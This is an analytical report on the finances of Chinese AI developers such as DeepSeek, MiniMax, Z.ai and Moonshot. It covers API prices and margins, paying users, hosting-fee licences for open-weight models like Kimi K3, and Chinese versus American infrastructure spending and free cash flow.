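The investment bank UBS estimates that Chinese API prices are often 10 to 20% of foreign ones, according to TechNode (2026), a site that covers Chinese technology. If Chinese prices average 10% of American ones, a revenue share of 10.2% means that the Chinese companies sell about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and price accounts for the whole revenue gap. If Chinese prices average 20% of American ones, the Chinese companies sell about half as much, so price accounts for a fivefold gap and lower sales for the remaining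 factor of two.

This arithmetic is rough because UBS's estimate covers API sales, while the revenue totals also include subscriptions. The Chinese companies also couldn't close the gap by charging American prices, since many of their customers chose them because they were cheap.

Customers' actual spending shows a similar difference. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026), an article about DeepSeek's price increase, reports that in June open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens that passed through Vercel, an American cloud platform for developers, but received less than 4% of the spending. Closed models therefore earned about ten times as much per token as open-weight models, a ratio similar to that on OpenRouter.

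The same article describes Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas who spends about $700 a month on AI. He pays $500 for Claude and ChatGPT, which he uses to plan and check the work, and $200 for models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi, which do about 90% of the tasks. The American models cost him over 20 times as much per task, but he uses them for the hardest ones. Some of the price gap therefore reflects differences in the kind of work customers buy.

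### Paying users

Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to figures 张 cites from the market researcher QuestMobile, but they bring in very little. Doubao earns less than 1 million yuan a day, which is under 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, per monthly user per year. The Economist's article *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* reports that ChatGPT took $1.7 billion through Apple's App Store alone in the 12 months to October 2025. That is about 30 times as much as Doubao makes in a year.

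MiniMax has better data on paying users. Its consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and 1.77 million of them, or about 6%, paid. The Information reported that about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid that year. The shares are similar, so MiniMax's problem is that it had far fewer users and charged less. ChatGPT had about 45 million paying users, 25 times as many. But MiniMax made 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026, so its figures are weak evidence of what people in China will pay.

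According to 张, a standard subscription costs about 55 yuan ($8) a month for MiniMax's video generator Hailuo and about 79 yuan ($12) for Z.ai's chatbot, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Around May 2026, ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan ($10, $30 and $75). 虎嗅网 reports an immediate backlash from users, who suspected that ByteDance would deliberately make the free version worse.

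If 5% of Doubao's, Qwen's and DeepSeek's monthly users each paid 68 yuan a month, their payments would total about $4.1 billion a year. That would be a big improvement for the apps, but it would only raise the Chinese companies' revenue from 10% to 14% of the American companies' revenue.

Free users also cost money. OpenAI was spending $3.9 billion a year on inference for people who didn't pay, or about $4.50 each. Even if a Doubao user cost only a tenth of that, the app would cost about $170 million a year to run, three times its revenue. Advertising can help. Advertisements in Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, brought in 20.9% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but the gross margin on MiniMax's consumer apps was still only 4.7%.

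### Profitable calls and unprofitable companies

An AI company's profit can be measured in three ways. The API margin is the share of API revenue left after the cost of running the models for API customers. The company's gross margin also covers its other products, including free chatbots. Net profit or loss is what remains after research, salaries and all other costs.

A company can do well on the first measure and badly on the last. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of API access and spends $17 million running the models for those customers, for an API margin of 83%. It also spends $38 million on a free chatbot, which leaves $45 million, a gross margin of 45%. If it then spends $150 million on research, it loses $105 million. At the same API margin, it would need another $127 million of sales to break even. If it kept only 18 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need another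 $583 million.

DeepSeek's API margin was 82.9% from January to July and its overall gross margin was 44.6%, according to 张 (2026), *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, which recounts figures from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. The Information relied on two people with knowledge of the company's finances. The figures came out while DeepSeek was raising money, when insiders had a reason to make the business look good.

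Epoch AI estimates a slightly lower API margin on DeepSeek's V4 models, at 70 to 80%. It attributes the margin to efficient inference and to DeepSeek using more than 70% of its computing power for training. The second reason might partly reflect accounting choices. If a company uses the same chips for training and for serving customers, assigning more of their cost to training raises the API margin but doesn't change the overall loss.

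The table compares DeepSeek with the three developers that publish accounts. Its last column divides the loss by revenue.

| Company | API margin | Company gross margin | Loss per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 83%, or 70–80% by Epoch AI's estimate | 45%, January–July 2026 | $1.51, January–July 2026 |
| Z.ai | 25%, first half of 2026 | 26%, first half of 2026 | $6.52, 2025 |
| MiniMax | Perhaps 25%, first half of 2026 | 18%, first half of 2026 | $3.07, first half of 2026 |
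| Anthropic | Over 80% | About 65% | $0.03, third quarter of 2026 (operating loss) |

The company margins are those Rhodium Group used, as reported by 凤凰网. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter, lower than DeepSeek's. Anthropic's is less certain because it is a forecast. 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) cites 63% for the whole of 2026, up from 40% in 2025.

The way a developer records sales through cloud partners can also change its gross margin. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, and the developer spends $30 running the model. If the developer books only the $80 it receives, its gross margin is 62.5%. If it books the full $100, its margin is 70% when it treats the partner's share as a selling expense, or 50% when it treats it as a direct cost. Differences of a few percentage points in gross margin between OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies therefore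 mean little.

Cheap API access can be very profitable if the developer runs its models efficiently enough, but DeepSeek's high margin is unusual in China. UBS puts typical Chinese API margins at 20 to 40%, and Z.ai's was 24.6% in the first half of 2026.

MiniMax's API margins seem to have gone from high to low in less than a year. Its sales of API access and other services to companies had a gross margin of 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, these sales brought in $73.9 million and consumer apps $42.6 million, according to TechNode (2026), but the whole company made only $20.8 million in gross profit. If the apps' margin was still 4.7%, the margin on sales to companies must have fallen to about 25%.

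MiniMax's gross margin fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 18% in the first half of 2026, a sharper drop than a comparison with the full-year figure would show. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives a margin of 25.4% for all of 2025. The 34% estimate comes from subtracting the first-half 2025 figures in MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) from the full-year figures. The 18% margin was still higher than the 12% in the first half of 2025, so whether the margin rose or fell depends on which period is used for comparison.

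### Research costs

MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research in the first half of 2026, more than 2.5 times its revenue, according to 虎嗅网. Much of the increase in that spending came from renting computing power to train new models. Quartr's *MiniMax Group (100) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives the company's loss as $358.0 million, or $293.0 million after adjustments.

Higher prices alone wouldn't have prevented that loss. With Anthropic's 65% gross margin, MiniMax would have made about $76 million in gross profit on the same revenue, roughly a quarter of what it spent on research. At its actual margin, it would have needed 14 times as much revenue just to pay for research.

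Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan on research in 2025, 4.4 times its revenue, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending*. The ratio is probably much lower now because revenue has grown very quickly since then. But each new model adds training costs, often before the previous one has earned much.

DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 935 million in all of 2025. Its average monthly loss rose by about 31%, from 78 million yuan to 102 million. 张 describes the 2026 loss as smaller, but that compares seven months with a full year.

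Anthropic spends far more than any of these companies but has far more revenue to cover it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for both research and customers' use, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 59% of its revenue. Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, so Anthropic was also unprofitable, but it came much closer to breaking even than MiniMax or Z.ai.

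Large groups can hide such losses by combining them with the results of their other businesses. Alibaba reported its AI applications separately for the first time in the June quarter. They had revenue of 3 billion yuan and an adjusted operating loss of 14 billion yuan. Alibaba's cloud business had an adjusted profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with operating margins of 39% for Amazon's cloud business and 34% for Google's. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, thinks Alibaba Cloud could reach 20%.

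### Z.ai's retreat from custom installations

Z.ai's gross margin fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, even though its API margin rose from 18.9% to 24.6%. The overall margin fell mainly because the company moved away from the more profitable work of installing models on the machines of government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. In 2025, for example, it worked with a Hangzhou city investment company on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance.

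These installations had a gross margin of 48.8% in 2025. If the margins on both kinds of business had stayed the same, the fall in installations' share of revenue from 73.7% to 13.5% would have cut the company's gross margin from 41% to about 23%. The better API margin offset a little of that drop.

Z.ai's revenue from installations also fell in absolute terms, from 534 million yuan in 2025, an average of 267 million per half-year, to about 129 million in the first half of 2026. The company said in its interim report that the costs of delivering and maintaining installations were hard to reduce, which limited economies of scale. A model for Hangzhou's flood defences needs its own engineers, and much of their work can't be reused for a bank, whereas an API customer can start using an existing model with almost no help.

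Z.ai's margin on installations was already falling, from 66.0% in 2024 to 48.8% in 2025. Its figures for the first half of 2026 imply a margin of about 35%. Giving up these contracts probably cost Z.ai some profit in the short run, but API sales can grow much faster.

ByteDance and Alibaba are better placed to keep doing custom work because they already have many corporate customers and their own clouds. ByteDance's Volcano Engine, for example, is developing financial models with an investment bank.

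### Price increases in China, cuts at OpenAI

Chinese AI developers both raised and cut prices during 2026. Z.ai raised its prices by 30% in February and ended discounts on first purchases. In June, *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) described steep API discounts by Chinese developers trying to keep customers from switching to DeepSeek. By August, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) was reporting a turn away from price competition, with higher prices and new commercial licences.

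DeepSeek made one of the largest price increases. From 17 August, a million output tokens from V4-Flash, its smaller model, cost 9 yuan at busy times, up 350%, and half that at quiet times. The price of a million output tokens from V4-Pro rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at quiet times.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is still much cheaper than Claude Opus 5, which costs $25 for the same amount of output, about 6 times V4-Pro's new peak price and 29 times its old one. Moonshot charges $15 for Kimi K3, or 60% of Anthropic's price, so the assumption that every Chinese model costs a tenth as much as an American one no longer holds.

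DeepSeek's API margin was high enough that it could raise prices and lose many customers without losing profit. On $100 of sales at the old prices, it made $83 in gross profit. If it doubled its prices and its costs per token stayed the same, it could lose up to 55% of its volume before its gross profit fell. This is useful because its customers can buy the same open-weight model from another host.

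Early evidence suggests the price increase raised DeepSeek's revenue. Its annualized revenue, which The Information put at $400 million to $500 million in July, had reportedly at least doubled by the end of September. Customers may also have been using more tokens, so the price increase may not explain all of the growth.

OpenAI was also cutting prices in the same weeks. A week after cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, it made Luna the default model in the free version of ChatGPT and allowed unlimited text conversations. In August it temporarily reduced the price of its more powerful Sol model by over 20%. 钛媒体's *OpenAI降价75%，奥特曼称是被DeepSeek逼的？* raises the possibility in its headline that DeepSeek forced OpenAI to cut prices, but in the remarks it reports, chief executive Sam Altman compared Sol's price with that of Anthropic's Fable 5.

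After an 80% price cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. Cheaper American models also give customers an alternative when a Chinese developer raises its prices, which will probably limit further increases by DeepSeek and the others.

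## Attempts to charge others for hosting open-weight models

A developer that raises its API price can lose customers to other hosts of the same model, so in July 2026 Moonshot began asking hosts to pay too. Bamboo Works wrote that month that commercial licensing was not a mainstream source of revenue for China's open models. According to 虎嗅网, Rhodium Group observed in September that cloud platforms still usually paid the original developer no licence fee.

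By October, Chinese news outlets were reporting that Amazon had agreed to share revenue with both Moonshot and Z.ai. Large cloud providers seem willing to pay for some open-weight models, but at current spending the fees could close only a small part of the tenfold revenue gap.

### From the MIT licence to the Kimi K3 licence

The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3-Flash, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell software without paying its developer, as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

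Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, was nearly as generous. AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in a database of software licences, classes it as permissive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot had added one condition: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". This condition could bring Moonshot publicity, but it did not require those companies to pay.

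Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page requires some companies that run a model-as-a-service business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The requirement applies if the company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

The $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, so a small cloud company that makes $25 million renting out servers and $1,000 from K3 has to sign. *Kimi's tightrope*, in the newsletter Interconnected, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

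The exemptions matter as much as the threshold. The table applies the licence to typical cases, assuming each company is above $20 million and doesn't buy K3 from Moonshot or a host it has certified.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Separate agreement needed? |
|---|---|
| A cloud company runs K3 and sells API access | Yes |
| The same cloud company builds K3 into its own shopping assistant | Yes, because it also sells model access |
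| A marketplace passes requests on to another host | No |
| A software company with no hosting business builds K3 into a coding tool | No, but a large product must display the name "Kimi K3" |
| A company runs K3 only for its own staff | No |

Moonshot wrote the K3 licence to charge companies that sell access to the model itself. Coinbase would still owe Moonshot nothing if it replaced Kimi K2.7 with K3 for its engineers. Cursor probably wouldn't owe anything either if it built its next coding model from K3, since its customers buy a finished tool.

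### What the hosts have agreed to

When the weights came out, Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter. Most charged Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, later found more than ten hosts, with prices still unusually close. By contrast, several hosts of GLM-5.3-Flash soon undercut Z.ai.

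The analysis found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. A revenue share would discourage price cuts, because it adds to the cost of every sale, but so would the expense of running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. (Tencent is also an investor in Moonshot.)

Moonshot's first known partners were fairly small. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that the chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Neither company gave a percentage.

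*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters story of 26 August carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3 services. It cites three people familiar with the talks. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had not agreed on the split, Moonshot's access to data or how to audit token use. The 30% was the most that Moonshot was asking for, though some later coverage treats it as the going rate.

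Fireworks AI was already offering K3 on Microsoft's AI platform by then, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on 30 July. If Fireworks runs the model and Microsoft only passes on requests, the licence requires an agreement from Fireworks but not from Microsoft.

Amazon was the first of the three to reach a deal, at least by Chinese accounts. It added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, on 21 September. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a news item from the financial outlet Yicai, that this put the rumored revenue sharing into effect and that Alibaba Cloud had a similar arrangement.

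Z.ai followed on 6 October, when GLM-5.3 became available on Bedrock. According to TMTPost's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*, Amazon shares revenue with Z.ai based on how much customers use the model. Z.ai had signed a similar contract with Alibaba Cloud and reached a preliminary understanding with Huawei Cloud. Amazon's reason for paying is less clear. If GLM-5.3 has the same MIT licence as the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, Amazon doesn't need to pay for permission to host it, and is presumably paying for something else, such as technical help or early access to new models.

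As of early December, neither developer seems to have published a percentage or any income from these deals. Amazon does not appear to have confirmed that it shares revenue, and neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have announced an agreement with Moonshot.

Amazon had also become a competitor. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) reported on 2 December that Amazon had released its own open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, which Amazon described as better value than K3. If Moonshot gets its 30%, Amazon keeps $70 of every $100 in K3 sales, compared with the full $100 for its own model.

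### Goldman Sachs's "paid weights"

In late July, Goldman Sachs predicted that Chinese developers might start charging cloud platforms to host their models, and called the idea "paid weights". Dina (2026) explains the argument in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, which is that a hosting fee would bring in money without closing the models. Dina writes that anyone can host K3 for free, but Moonshot had published its new licence the day before.

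JRJ's *智谱GLM-5.3接入亚马逊云科技Bedrock，智谱与多家云厂商达成收入分成安排* (2026), a note that the Chinese financial site generated with AI, reports that Goldman has since raised its forecast of Z.ai's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion. One reason was new terms with Chinese and foreign hyperscalers from October.

The new terms probably account for well under $500 million. At a 30% share, hosts would have to sell Z.ai's models at a rate of about $1.7 billion a year to produce that much. Customers worldwide spend roughly $4 billion a year on all Chinese open models, based on Menlo's estimates, including what they buy directly from the developers.

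### Whether Moonshot could enforce its licence

A software licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, a host doesn't need permission to copy them. 张 reports that Epoch AI considers the law on this unsettled. American copyright generally requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights.

Moonshot probably has a stronger claim to the code it distributes with K3, but that may not help it much, because the download page has instructions for running the model with vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many hosts use.

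A signed contract gives Moonshot a stronger legal position, but only against the company that signed it. Contracts can also be much more restrictive than the public licence. Databricks, an American data software company, offers Kimi models on terms that forbid customers to use them to build or improve a competing AI system. The K3 licence, which covers anyone who downloads the weights, contains no such ban.

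Doubts about copyright may matter less to Amazon than to a small host. By refusing to pay Moonshot, Amazon would save a percentage of one product's sales but risk a lawsuit, bad publicity and losing access to Moonshot's next model. A small host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue would risk less.

Moonshot would also have to find out how much it is owed. It can see the requests that go through its own API but not those that a host handles, so it has to rely on the host's records. An auditor could compare token logs with customers' bills, but would need access to data that cloud companies guard closely. If Amazon takes 20% off a customer's whole cloud bill, Amazon and Moonshot also have to agree on how much of the discount to apply to K3.

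Modified models are even harder to trace. The licence covers derivatives, but a host could retrain K3 slightly and sell it under another name. Moonshot would then have to recognize the model from its answers.

Moonshot will miss out on some revenue even if everyone follows the licence. *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a guide reposted by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, explains how to run the model on machines rented from Amazon. A company that does this for its own staff pays Amazon for the computing but pays Moonshot nothing. Analysts told Reuters that few customers would run such a large model themselves. However, those that can afford to are likely to be among the heaviest users, who would otherwise pay Moonshot the most.

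Signing contracts with American companies also creates a political risk. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has argued that downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of information that the US government can't easily prohibit. A contract with Moonshot is a business transaction, so the Commerce Department could try to block it, and sanctions on Moonshot would make the contract illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable and obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from copying.

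### Whether customers would switch

A 30% fee takes $4.50 of K3's $15 output price, slightly more than Z.ai's price for GLM-5.2, which Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives as $4.40. Without the fee, a host could charge $10.50 and earn the same per token, but K3 would still cost more than twice as much as GLM-5.2. Customers who pay for K3 must be choosing it for its quality, so the fee alone probably wouldn't drive many of them away.

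The same fee would hurt a cheap model far more. A host that had to hand over 30% of its revenue would need to raise its price by 43% to keep the same amount per token. Customers of GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, could easily switch to a host that hadn't agreed to the fee, or to another small model with an MIT licence. Fees therefore seem workable only for a model that is clearly better than the free alternatives, and such a lead may last only a few months before a rival like Amazon's new model catches up.

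### What a 30% share would add

For a developer to earn another $1 billion a year from a 30% share, hosts would have to sell $3.3 billion worth of access to its models. At 20% they would have to sell $5 billion, and at 10%, $10 billion.

An extra $1 billion would double Moonshot's revenue but raise the Chinese total only from $10.7 billion to $11.7 billion, or 11.1% of OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion. The ratio would rise a little more if the sales replaced some of the American companies' own. K3 costs 60% as much as Claude Opus 5, so if all $3.3 billion in sales replaced the same amount of work by Opus, Anthropic would lose about $5.6 billion and the ratio would be 11.8%.

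Chinese developers seem far from earning even $1 billion in hosting fees. If outside hosts made every sale in the $4 billion market for Chinese open models and paid 30% on all of it, the developers would receive $1.2 billion in total, which would bring their revenue to 11.3% of OpenAI and Anthropic's. Reaching 20% through hosting fees alone would take about $34 billion of hosted sales. The market could grow quickly if more customers chose models as expensive as K3, but it would have to grow more than eightfold.

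Revenue understates what these fees are worth to a developer, because the host pays for the computing. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Moonshot's own API and Moonshot's margin is 25%, about the same as Z.ai's. Moonshot keeps $25 after paying to run the model. If the customer instead spends the $100 with a host that pays Moonshot a 30% share, Moonshot's revenue falls to $30, but it keeps nearly all of that and needs no chips to earn it. Its contribution to Rhodium Group's total would fall by $70, while its gross profit would rise by about $5.

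On the same assumptions, $1 billion in fees would yield as much gross profit as $4 billion of API sales. This comparison is more relevant to Tian and Wright's question about who can afford to expand than the change from 10.2% to 11.1%. DeepSeek would gain much less from sending its customers to a host because its API margin is far higher.

### Keeping the strongest models closed

A developer can avoid all these problems by not releasing the weights. Alibaba did this with Qwen3.6-Plus, and Z.ai did it with GLM-5-Turbo. Interconnected notes that Alibaba has offered its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud.

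Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, but according to Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company opened the later ones. As a compromise, it sold K3 only on its own platform for 11 days from 16 July before releasing the weights. It couldn't take full advantage of this period because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it had to stop accepting new customers for a time.

Alibaba has far more computing power and can sell Qwen's users other cloud services, so it gains more from exclusivity. Yet in August, Exploring ChatGPT reported that Alibaba was preparing a licence similar to Moonshot's for Qwen3.8 Max, under which major commercial users would share some of their revenue.

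## What companies report about infrastructure spending and cash flow

Hosting fees would let a Chinese developer earn money without buying chips, but another company would still have to buy them. Tian and Wright surveyed 13 companies to see how much the main buyers were spending. They covered the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the state telecoms operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom; the AI labs Z.ai and MiniMax; and the independent data center operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei.

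Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI infrastructure capex to rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which implies about 459 billion yuan in 2025. It forecasts another 39% increase in 2027, to "over 1.2 trillion yuan" ($193 billion), though the growth rate and the dollar figure both imply a total closer to 1.3 trillion yuan. It puts US data center investment at around $800 billion in 2026, nearly six times the Chinese figure.

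### From guidance to a forecast

The forecast is based largely on guidance, which is what managers tell investors they plan to spend. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan over three years. Tencent said its 2025 capex would be a "low teens" percentage of revenue, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*.

A researcher has to convert companies' statements about spending into yuan for the same calendar year and then estimate how much of the money is for AI. If a company expects revenue of 800 billion yuan and plans to spend 13% of it on capex, that is 104 billion yuan. If 80% of the capex is for AI, the researcher adds about 83 billion to the total for AI spending. The AI share is often a guess, because companies report capex as one sum. Tencent's third-quarter filing, for example, includes land, office campuses and intellectual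 property in its capex along with computers and data centers.

Guidance can also be badly wrong. Tencent spent 10.7% of its revenue on capex in the first nine months of 2025, and Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* reports that the company then lowered its guidance for the year because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In 2026 Tencent spent more than forecast. Analysts expected capex of 32.1 billion yuan in the second quarter, and the company spent 52.8 billion, according to 万 in *腾讯Q2营收同比增长11%超预期*. JPMorgan had already raised its full-year forecast to 200 billion. Tencent had spent 166 billion by the end of September, and another quarter like the third would bring the total to nearly 250 billion.

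Alibaba is also spending faster than planned. Its capital expenditure was about 244 billion yuan in the 18 months from April 2025, equal to 64% of its three-year budget, though some of that was probably for things outside the plan.

### ByteDance's place in the total

Tian and Wright describe all 13 companies as listed, but Huawei belongs to its employees and has never listed its shares. This matters little, because Huawei publishes accounts anyway. The absence of ByteDance from the 13 is a bigger problem, because Rhodium Group says ByteDance's enlarged spending plan contributes more than any other company's to the growth in 2026.

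The 932 billion yuan spending forecast almost certainly includes ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan on capex in the first half of 2026, or 416 billion a year at the same pace. Without ByteDance, the ten other companies in the survey would have to spend the remaining 516 billion, which is more than the whole group spent in 2025. Apparently the financing survey covers 13 firms and the spending forecast covers those firms plus ByteDance.

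ByteDance's spending is hard to establish. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports plans for up to $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan. 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) guessed in August that ByteDance was spending at least roughly as much as Tencent, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba together might be spending close to 150 billion yuan a quarter on AI. Subtracting the 100 billion yuan that the title gives for Alibaba and Tencent leaves about 50 billion a quarter for ByteDance, or 200 billion a year. The two figures for ByteDance differ by 270 billion yuan, more than a quarter of Rhodium Group's forecast for the whole country.

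Outsiders can't settle this from ByteDance's accounts because it doesn't publish any. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) had the same difficulty when they mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. The largest tenant, presumably ByteDance, files no annual report, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

### Other estimates of the spending gap

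Moody's, a credit rating agency, and Capital Group, an American investment manager, have made their own estimates. Lee gives Capital Group's in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

| Estimate | China, 2025 | China, 2026 | United States, 2026 | US spending as a multiple of China's, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | about $68 billion | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 5.8 |
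| Moody's | about $65 billion | about $140 billion | over $785 billion | 5.6 |
| Capital Group | $57 billion | $118 billion | $791 billion | 6.7 |

The estimates are close, but the match between the Chinese totals is partly coincidence, because Moody's counts leading technology companies while Rhodium Group also counts telecoms operators. They differ more for 2027, when Moody's expects spending of $165 billion in China and Rhodium Group expects $193 billion. American spending could approach $1 trillion that year, which would make the higher Chinese figure about a fifth of the American total.

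All three American totals are close to the big technology companies' entire capex, which includes ordinary cloud computing, while Rhodium Group's Chinese total is for AI infrastructure. Counting American AI spending more strictly would narrow the gap somewhat. Caixin reports that Moody's also puts the six largest American companies' data center lease commitments at about $1.2 trillion, including over $820 billion for leases that haven't started.

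Researchers at Renmin University expected large technology companies, including ByteDance, and the three telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That is only 7% above the amount implied by Rhodium Group's growth rate. Bank of America's estimate for the whole country was 700 billion yuan, according to The Daily Star, so a wider definition can raise the total by over 40%.

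*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026) cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American data center investment in 2025 was ten times China's, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If China spent $68 billion, American spending would have been $680 billion, but Capital Group puts it at $425 billion, a little over six times the Chinese figure. The investment bank CICC also put the gap at six times, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). Rhodium's estimate probably uses a narrower measure of Chinese spending, and it shouldn't be compared with the $139 billion to conclude that the gap nearly halved in a year.

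China has roughly half as much data center capacity as the United States, a much larger share than its share of spending. Moody's cites International Energy Agency figures of 28 gigawatts in China and 52 in the United States at the end of 2025. Everlyn and colleagues put China at over 24 gigawatts and the United States at 56 by the end of 2026. Chinese data centers cost less to build, and many of them predate the AI boom. Gigawatts also measure electricity, so a data center full of older chips can draw as much power as one full of Nvidia's latest and do far less computing.

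### The fall in free cash flow

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, an average of 85 billion per half-year. In the first half of 2026, it was minus 16 billion, about 101 billion yuan ($15 billion) below that average.

In the same periods, the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. That was about $82 billion below their average half-year, a drop more than five times as large as that of the Chinese companies, but their cash flow remained slightly positive.

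Tencent's free cash flow fell within the half-year, from 56.7 billion yuan in the first quarter to minus 13.8 billion in the second. Alibaba's was minus 44.7 billion in the second quarter. Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow had last been negative in 2019.

Third-quarter results, published two months after Rhodium Group's study, were worse. The table combines figures from Tencent, 郑's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026), Alibaba's June-quarter filing (阿里巴巴, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告*, 2026), and Yicai's report on Alibaba's September quarter.

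| Billion yuan, 2026 | Tencent, April–June | Tencent, July–September | Alibaba, April–June | Alibaba, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 52.8 | 81.4 | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Cash from operations | 52.7 | 2.6 | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Tencent and Alibaba had a combined free cash flow of minus 104 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the shortfall that Tian and Wright reported for three companies over half a year. In early September, Moody's had predicted that free cash flow would decline sharply in 2026 and 2027 and could become negative at several Chinese companies. Moody's was right about the direction, but free cash flow at Tencent and Alibaba was already negative.

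### Tencent's prepayments

Tencent's cash from operations fell to almost nothing in the third quarter although the company was still very profitable. Most of the difference came from paying in advance for computing power.

Suppose Tencent pays 10 billion yuan in June for computing power that a supplier will deliver the following year. Tencent subtracts the payment from its cash from operations in June, but its capex doesn't change that month. If the payment is for servers that Tencent will own, they count as capex on delivery. If it is for rented machines, it becomes an operating cost and may never appear in capex.

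Tencent prepaid about 51 billion yuan in this way in the second quarter. Without the prepayments, its free cash flow would have been positive, at 37.6 billion yuan in the second quarter and 16.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure means that Tencent prepaid about 86 billion that quarter. The business still generates cash, but it had less left over each quarter even before the prepayments.

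虎嗅网 warns against adding capex, capex payments and prepayments together, because the same server can appear in capex in one quarter and in payments in another. In the second quarter, Tencent's capex of 52.8 billion yuan records what it acquired, and its capex payments of 59.3 billion record what it paid. (Rhodium Group's figure of 59 billion for Tencent's "capex" is the capex payments.) Payments and prepayments can be added because they are separate outflows of cash, and together they came to about 111 billion yuan in the second quarter and 151 billion in the third. Tencent therefore spent nearly twice as much cash on infrastructure as its capex suggests.

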